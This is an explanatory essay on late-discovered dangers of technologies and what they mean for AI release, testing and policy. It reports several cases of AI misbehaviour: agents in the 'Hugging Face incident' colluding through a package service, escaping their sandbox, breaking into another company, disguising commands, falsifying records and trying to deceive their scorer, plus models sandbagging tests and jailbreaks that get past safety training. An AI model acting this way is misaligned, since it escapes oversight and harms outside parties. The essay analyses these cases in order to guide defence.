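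If the same search can also produce a defence, a 50% chance of a dangerous discovery means a smaller chance of disaster, because the defence may come first. If each unit of effort is three times as likely to produce the defence as the danger, the defence comes first 75% of the time. That share stays the same however fast people search, because faster searching brings both discoveries forward equally. In software, a defender who finds a flaw can also have it fixed, which removes that danger. This helps less when thousands of flaws remain, because an attacker who loses one can look for another.

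But a defence also has to reach the people who need it, and faster searching does little to speed that up. Suppose a danger and its defence each take an average of ten years to find, and the defence then takes two years to install. The danger arrives before the defence is in place 59% of the time. If people search ten times as fast and installation still takes two years, the figure rises to 93%.

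## What the pattern means for advanced AI

The argument that AI will bring late discoveries of its own has three steps:

1. A general-purpose AI system has more possible uses than anyone can test.
2. People therefore find some of its uses, including dangerous ones, only after its release.
3. Some releases are permanent.

If all three are true, somebody may eventually find a dangerous use for a system that nobody can withdraw.

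The cases support the second step best. GPT-3 was public for about two years before anyone reported prompt injection, and Intel sold vulnerable processors for about 22 years before anyone built a working attack. But the cases were chosen because they involved late discoveries, so they cannot show how often such discoveries happen.

The older cases offer little support for the first step, because chlorine and airliners have far fewer uses than a system that responds to any written request. Research on AI models is better evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training. Someone who had tried only the present tense would have recorded a refusal and missed this weakness.

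The third step depends on the kind of release. Johnson & Johnson could recall its capsules, but nobody can recall a file that strangers have copied.

The argument is a good reason to prepare for surprises, but it doesn't show how bad a dangerous new use would be. People have found several unexpected ways to use or misuse GPT-3, and none caused a catastrophe.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, which gives the developer much more control over its use than a chemical company had over its products in 1915. The developer can log requests, close accounts, add a filter overnight or withdraw the model. Anthropic noticed the espionage campaign of September 2025 because it could see the attackers' requests to Claude. This control has limits because harmful requests can look harmless individually, as they did in that campaign.

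In other ways, AI is harder to manage than the older technologies. According to Bengio and colleagues, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so a new trick can spread quickly. A few models also underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so a flaw in one model can affect every product built on it. Better elicitation can make a model more capable long after its release.

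Developers who release a model's weights lose nearly all control over it. Users can remove the safeguards, sometimes very easily. Anderljung and Hazell note that deleting a few lines of code switched off the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers can put hidden patterns in a model's parameters to help trace copies, but users may be able to defeat this by modifying the model.

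The best time to prevent misuse of an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising, though it seems to work better for broad subjects than for narrow behaviours. Attempts to make a trained model forget a subject have been less reliable. Filtering also requires the developer to know which subjects are dangerous, so it offers little protection against a use nobody has thought of.

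Open release has benefits too, because outside researchers can study the model closely and may find its dangers sooner, although they cannot withdraw the model if they find one.

*International AI Safety Report* (2025), in a November update, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that still holds, a developer who discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can restrict it, but has only months before people can download a model with a similar ability.

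### What a test before release can show

One working attack proves that a model has a dangerous ability, but even ten thousand failed attempts can't prove that it has none, because the testers might have used the wrong prompts, tools or language.

Suppose testers send a model 10,000 requests and get no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, dangerous answers could still make up as many as 3 in 10,000 responses to requests of that kind. If the public sends a billion such requests a week, that rate would produce 300,000 dangerous answers. The calculation covers only the kinds of request the testers thought of.

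Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real behaviour the evaluation gap. In one study they cite, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests hardly changed. Models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, and in experiments some have performed below their ability on tests.

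Companies also hire red teams, who act as attackers and adapt their methods to the model. Their results depend heavily on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025. The frameworks describe how each company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Several include if-then commitments, in which the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. Some companies rightly added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

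However, a company can do this only for dangers it has already listed. If American aviation regulators had written such a framework in 2000, it would probably have covered bombs and hostage-taking. Some companies also consider a new model's marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models, but many small additions could add up to a large risk. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues note that, before a model is released, there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

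### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents found dangerous uses for ordinary software without human direction. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around these limits by misusing an internal service for installing software packages. They left messages for one another in it and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

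OpenAI gave three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, access to its records. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already found a way to produce the hidden strings without solving the tasks. In their written reasoning, they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the strings, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

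Programmers use package services to install software, but hundreds of agents used one as a message board. The discovery was fast, though the harm was small compared with the harm in the older cases. An agent left the first known message during training on 12 May, and the break-in began 60 days later.

Some of this was foreseeable. The test was meant to measure how well the models could attack software, so their skill was no surprise. Researchers had also known for at least a decade about reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Many of the tasks made cheating more likely, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed.

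OpenAI even had direct warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. When heavy agent activity caused the package service to fail in early July, the people in charge of the response did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. As with the flight-school reports of 2001, the information did not reach the people who needed it.

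Other parts of the incident surprised even the investigators. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), one of them lists five things she had been wrong about: the number of agents, the amount of secret messaging, the motive, the agents' willingness to risk failing their own tasks to help the group, and their efforts to falsify records. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained commands disguised as other commands. The agents also exploited previously unknown software flaws in a system that OpenAI had tested and considered secure.

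Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover. This is a personal view, and nobody knows how to measure that distance. The investigation was also limited, because the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, focused on one week in July and did not check the company's own account.

### Six responses

The most useful way to compare policies is to ask what each would have changed in a real case.

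| Response | Past case | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Extortion with Claude Code, 2025 | Identity checks could have exposed the criminal's claim to be a security tester |
| Monitoring | Hugging Face, 2026 | An alert more than a day before the break-in, by OpenAI's estimate |
| Incident reporting | Hugging Face, 2026 | The people who rebuilt the package service would have known what had happened in May |
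| Coordinated disclosure | Prompt injection, 2022 | Little, because the private report gave OpenAI four months but nobody had a fix |
| Searching before attackers do | The old FreeBSD flaw | A check against MIT's 2007 fix could have removed the flaw years before a model found it |
| Hardening targets | Tylenol, 1982 | A seal costing a cent or two would have made the tampering visible |

Staged access means releasing a model to a small group first, so that the developer can still change course if the group finds something dangerous. Its main weakness is that a small group does little searching. Suppose 10,000 people use a model for six months before it goes to 100 million. If everyone explores it equally, the public will match the group's six months of searching in 26 minutes. If each early user searches a thousand times as hard as an ordinary one, the public will need 18 days. Staged access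 therefore works best with skilled testers, and even then it mostly catches dangers that are easy to find.

Monitoring can catch a use that nobody predicted, as long as the use looks unusual. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that they would have given more than a day's warning, but this may be too optimistic because it improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. The company now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

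Incident reports are more useful when they explain causes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a proposal from METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work. Outside researchers would find out which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower ones that could establish basic facts sooner. The passengers of Flight 93 could use the news of the earlier crashes only because it reached them in time, and early findings could likewise help other companies that run similar tests.

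Coordinated disclosure, which means telling the people who can fix a problem before telling the public, worked for the gap in DNA screening. For AI, a government office could receive reports of dangerous abilities from developers and outside researchers, then pass them to whoever runs the systems at risk.

Searching first has become cheaper now that models can look for flaws, but software maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle.

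Hardening targets is the only one of the six responses that does not require identifying the attacker or the model. It would work equally well against a criminal, a spy or an agent that has escaped from a test. But it is slow, and it can cause new problems, as the locked cockpit door did on the Germanwings flight.

### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for hardening targets in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, because a model usually lacks the context to tell whether a request is harmful. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and a model that can't tell which must either refuse honest users or help criminals. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work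 against fraudulent messages regardless of who or what wrote them.

Test results support the view that refusals are unreliable. According to the 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and a government can easily afford to train one. They would rather societies prepare to absorb shocks, and they want defenders to have the best models so that defenders can find flaws before attackers do.

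Anderljung and Hazell argued for limits on access in 2023. They accept that measures close to the harm are usually better targeted, because by then people know more about what the attacker is doing. But they favour restricting an ability when later defences would not be effective enough, when the harm would be very large, or when a restriction would barely affect legitimate users. Nuclear weapons are their clearest example of the first condition. There is no good defence against a nuclear explosion, so governments try to control who can build a bomb.

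To decide whether a restriction is worthwhile, they in effect multiply two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The second is the share of misuse the restriction prevents divided by the share of legitimate use it prevents. Suppose a model does $1 billion of good and $100 million of harm a year, and a restriction would stop 90% of the misuse and 5% of the legitimate use. The product is 0.1 × 18, or 1.8. A product above 1 favours the restriction, which here would prevent $90 million of harm and lose $50 million in benefits.

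Late discovery makes this calculation difficult because when a model comes out, nobody knows how much harm it will do. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there are no comparable past events to base them on. This criticism of the estimates is fair, but it does not show that the risk is small.

Attackers do not share the caution about regulation and accidents that is expected to slow AI's spread in important work, as the rapid spread of the 2025 espionage method showed. This weakens the argument that slow adoption will leave time to build defences.

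Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that agents trained to maximise a single score over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently of roughly this kind. They were both ineffective and dangerous, since they gained nothing on their test but broke into another company while trying. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that defences outside the model, such as better isolation and monitoring, would have stopped the agents.

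The two sides agree on more than they appear to. Narayanan and Kapoor support early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, whatever form AI takes. They recommend promoting open models only cautiously and being ready to change course. The two sides disagree mainly about the few abilities that could do enormous harm before anyone has built a defence.

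Limits on access to those abilities are worth having, but mainly because they give defenders time to prepare. If open-weight models are less than a year behind, defenders will have less than a year. Even the seals on medicine bottles took 16 months to reach every shop, so a restriction will achieve little unless defenders start work as soon as they learn of the danger.

### Warning without helping attackers

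Warning defenders about a danger can also give attackers ideas. Bostrom uses the term "attention hazard" for the risk that comes from drawing attention to an idea, even one that is already public.

Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons is the standard example. In an April 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, a close ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern that they were simple to make from easily available materials. Al-Qaeda later tried to grow anthrax in Afghanistan but never carried out a biological attack.

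The memo is good evidence that public warnings can influence an attacker, but it is only one man's account. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo had been news around the world four years earlier, so al-Qaeda might have become interested without the warnings. The same warnings also gave governments a reason to prepare, so it is hard to know how much harm withholding them would have done.

Al-Zawahiri said the claim that the weapons were easy to make caught al-Qaeda's attention. Officials could have asked for vaccines and better disease surveillance without repeating that claim in public. The same approach would suit many warnings about AI. For example, a researcher can tell hospitals to keep backups offline without announcing how little it costs to attack a hospital with a model.

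Keeping quiet about a dangerous use makes less sense when ordinary people need the warning to protect themselves, as airline crews and passengers did in 2001, or when attackers already know about it. After the first attack on a new kind of target, other attackers learn little from a public warning that they haven't already learned from the news.

AI systems can now use public information too. Some of the agents in the ExploitGym test reached the internet and read the paper and code that the test's creators had published. They learned from the code how to produce the hidden strings. They also learned from the paper that a scorer might check their methods, so they looked for ways to deceive it. Researchers publish such details so that others can check and repeat their work. Researchers may now need to keep part of a test private, or at least assume that the model taking it has read how it is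 scored.
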